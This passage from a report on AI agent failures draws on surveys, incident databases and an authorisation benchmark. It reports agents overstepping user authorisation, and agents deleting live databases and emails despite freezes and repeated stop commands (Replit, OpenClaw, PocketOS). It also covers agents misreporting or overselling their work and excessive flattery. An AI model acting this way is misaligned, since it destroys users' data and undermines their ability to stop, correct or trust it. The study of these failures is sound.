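Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users, nearly half of them software engineers. Each person read scenarios illustrating five of the failures and said whether they had experienced them, so 14 to 17 people answered about each type. How many people had experienced a failure had almost no relation to how often Reddit users reported it (rank correlation 0.03). For example, 13 of 16 people had experienced excessive flattery or apology from an agent, but it made up only 1.3% of the Reddit reports.

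Eleven of 17 people had experienced idle running. With so few answers, the true share among similar users could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 83%. The count also includes anyone who had experienced this failure even once, so it is weak evidence of how often it happens.

The survey is more useful for what respondents thought of each type of failure. On average, they rated the seriousness of over-escalation at 1.9 out of 5 and premature stopping at 2.4, both well below most other types. They considered under-escalation more serious and harder to notice. The owner sees a needless question but may never learn of a decision the agent should have brought to them. Reports therefore probably miss under-escalation more often than over-escalation, regardless of how common each is.

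### When people could not step in

Wang and colleagues drew their 695 incidents from two public databases that rely largely on press reports, which tend to cover more serious failures. They classed 453 as low autonomy, where a person was involved in everything the system did, and 242 as high autonomy, where the system did more on its own. Three of their 12 types of failure concern people who couldn't take control when they needed to.

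| Type of failure | What went wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control | The person couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the system | 45 | 36 | 81 |
| No timely intervention | People could see the failure, but too late to prevent its effect | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Failed intervention | Someone tried to stop the system or take over, but didn't regain control | 25 | 17 | 42 |

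An incident can belong to more than one type, so the totals can't simply be added together.

Lack of time played a part in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents but only 1% of the others. The difference is much smaller for insufficient control (15% and 10%) and failed intervention (7% and 6%). Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the sizes of these counts, because they reflect what journalists chose to cover and the high-autonomy cases are mostly more recent. Even so, the wide gap for lack of time is hard to explain by news coverage alone. An obvious cause is that an agent that takes many steps between contacts with a person can complete a harmful one before anybody sees it.

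Keeping autonomy low doesn't guarantee control, however. A German man's Alexa speaker started playing music at full volume at 2 am while he was out. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and it played until neighbours called the police, who entered the flat and unplugged it. In a high-autonomy case, an Australian telephone company's software kept mistakenly sending technicians to jobs while staff tried to stop it. Cutting the power would have ended the music at any point, but the company also had to deal with the technicians already on the road.

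### Going beyond what the user allowed

Incident databases leave out the times an agent stayed within its limits, but a benchmark can count these as well as the violations. For *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 short tasks based on 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user hadn't authorised. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent might find the right fix but also post on the forum from the user's account, revealing sensitive code.

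The researchers didn't block such actions, because they wanted to see whether agents would hold back on their own. Every task could be completed in a permitted way, and the agent could ask a simulated user questions. The researchers ran each task in 24 configurations, combining four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something its user hadn't authorised. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations.

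Agents overstepped at almost the same rate when the models reasoned for longer (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). They also overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed, so an owner who checked only the finished customer list would miss this kind of failure. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so protection against attackers would still leave much of the overstepping.

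Zhang and colleagues overgeneralize when they conclude that a person who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. They based the tasks on known failures and added pressures that might lead an agent to overstep, so everyday tasks would probably produce a lower rate. However, they counted only the oversteps they had defined in advance for each task, so they may have missed others.

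Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for model, harness, reasoning effort and task subject. But the agents chose when to ask. They may have asked mainly when the limit was easy to recognise, in which case they might have respected it without asking.

Even if asking caused the whole difference, bringing every run to the 14.0% rate would reduce the number of runs with an overstep by only about a quarter. An agent can ask about one action and then take another without asking, and a question can't prevent an overstep that the agent doesn't recognise as one. The simulated user was also more reliable than a busy shop owner could be, because it answered every question and never approved anything outside the limits.

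### Three deletions

Wang and colleagues describe three incidents in which an agent deleted something important. In one, a person had given a clear instruction. In another, a person sent repeated stop commands, and in the third, a person had almost no time to act.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of a company founder's business. The founder had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the instruction several times. The agent later reported that it had deleted everything "without permission during an active code and action freeze".

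Limits like this one are a normal part of working with an agent. In the 11,579 sessions that *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined, developers set explicit limits on what their coding assistants could do.

The agent seems to have understood the freeze but not followed it. The founder had already repeated the instruction, and the agent's report described the freeze accurately, although the founder may have just reminded it. On the conversational account, if the agent had misunderstood, the founder would have seen this in its next reply and corrected it. But conversation analysis doesn't try to explain why someone breaks a rule they have understood. Giving the agent read-only access to the database during the freeze would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent had understood.

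Agents may also forget an early instruction, but this seems to be a less common cause. In the coding sessions Tang and colleagues studied, 36.5% of breakdowns came from the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received, and 4.3% from losing earlier context. A language model assigned these causes and agreed with experts 72% of the time, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference is large.

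**OpenClaw.** The user mentioned earlier, whose agent kept deleting her email despite her repeated commands to stop, was a director at Meta who worked on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said. By the time she ended the process on her computer, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

When two people talk at once, one usually gives way quickly because each can hear the other. Here the fault may have been in the channel, if the agent didn't receive her messages until it had finished a batch of deletions, or in the model's response, if it read them and continued. A stop button that the harness handled directly, and that she could reach from her phone, would have worked in either case. Clearer wording might have helped if the model was misreading her, but "stop" is already very clear.

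A Cursor agent was doing a routine job for the company PocketOS in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. It used an access token (a password for software) issued for managing web addresses, but the token also let it delete data in the live system. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the company's live database and the backups of the storage that held it.

Nine seconds is about 45 times the typical gap between turns in conversation, and longer than drivers took on average to resume control of an automated car. But most of those drivers had a warning and were already sitting at the controls, whereas someone watching the PocketOS agent would have had to notice the command, realise that it affected the live system and find a way to stop it.

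The agent could have asked before deleting anything, but whether that would have saved the database depends on what it knew. If it believed it was deleting test data, it might have asked, "Shall I delete the test data?", and a careful person could have said yes. A token that worked only for web addresses would have blocked the command whatever the agent believed. So would a hosting service that refused to delete live data and its backups with the same token. If the service had kept deleted databases for a week, the nine-second deletion could have been undone.

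Afterwards the agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." Like the report from Replit's agent, this was frank, and in a conversation it would count as taking responsibility. But it is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible confession without any record of why it chose an earlier action. Investigators would learn more from the command log and the list of the token's permissions.

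### What conversation explains

The conversational account does better with some of these failures than with others.

| Failure | What conversation would lead one to expect | Does this explain the failure? | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-escalation | A question obliges the other person to reply | It explains the annoyance, but not why the agent thought the question necessary | Better judgement of what an answer is worth |
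| Under-escalation | If nobody else speaks, the current speaker may continue | Partly, when an agent takes silence as consent | A rule to ask and wait before irreversible actions |
| Idle running | A listener notices within seconds when talk stops | It explains why a user who sees a "working" message keeps waiting, but not why the agent is stuck | Visible counts of finished work, and limits on time and spending |
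| Premature stopping | People take over where a turn sounds complete | Yes, if the agent presents unfinished work as finished | Automatic checks, and a list of what remains |
| Overstepping authority | People rely on a shared sense of who decides | Partly, when the request is vague | Clear limits, backed by restricted access |
| Deletion during a freeze (Replit) | Repeating an instruction clears up a misunderstanding | No | Access that lets the agent read but not change data |
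| Ignored stop commands (OpenClaw) | One speaker soon gives way | No | A stop control outside the model |
| Deletion in nine seconds (PocketOS) | Someone who objects can come in at the next possible ending | No | Narrower access and protected backups |

Better communication would help with failures of timing, signalling and understanding. An agent can ask about a vague goal before it starts, instead of after half the work depends on a guess. It can also show when it is stuck rather than busy. False reports are another failure of signalling. Reddit users complained 679 times that an agent had misreported what it had done, more than twice as often as they complained of under-escalation. Agents oversold their success, a similar problem, in 1.8% of the *SWE-chat* sessions, according to an analysis by the research organisation Transluce that Baumann and colleagues cite. At that rate, a developer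 who ran five sessions a day would see such a report about once every 11 days.

Comparing these exchanges to conversation sometimes explains the user's part in a failure better than the agent's. A user waits for a stalled agent because the word "working" suggests that more is coming. The agent may be stalled because it keeps trying the same command. A more accurate message wouldn't stop the loop, but it would let the user stop it sooner.

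Making agents more courteous would do much less to fix problems with permissions, memory, speed and stop channels. A courteous agent with the PocketOS token could still have deleted the database, and one that promised to respect a freeze could later lose that promise from its memory. Even a well-written announcement comes too late if the action takes effect before anyone can read it. An agent also can't respond to a stop command that hasn't reached it. Fixing these faults requires changes to the software around the model and to the services it uses.

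The two kinds of remedy can sometimes replace each other. Asking before every deletion would reduce the danger of a token with too many permissions, provided the agent knew what it was about to delete. Restricted access can make a misunderstanding harmless. But restrictions work best for actions that someone can name in advance, such as deleting a live database or sending an email. In the customer task, a lock on the mail tool would keep the 312 emails from going out early. It wouldn't reveal that the agent had kept the older of two addresses, so the emails would go out with the mistake still in the list once the owner removed the lock.
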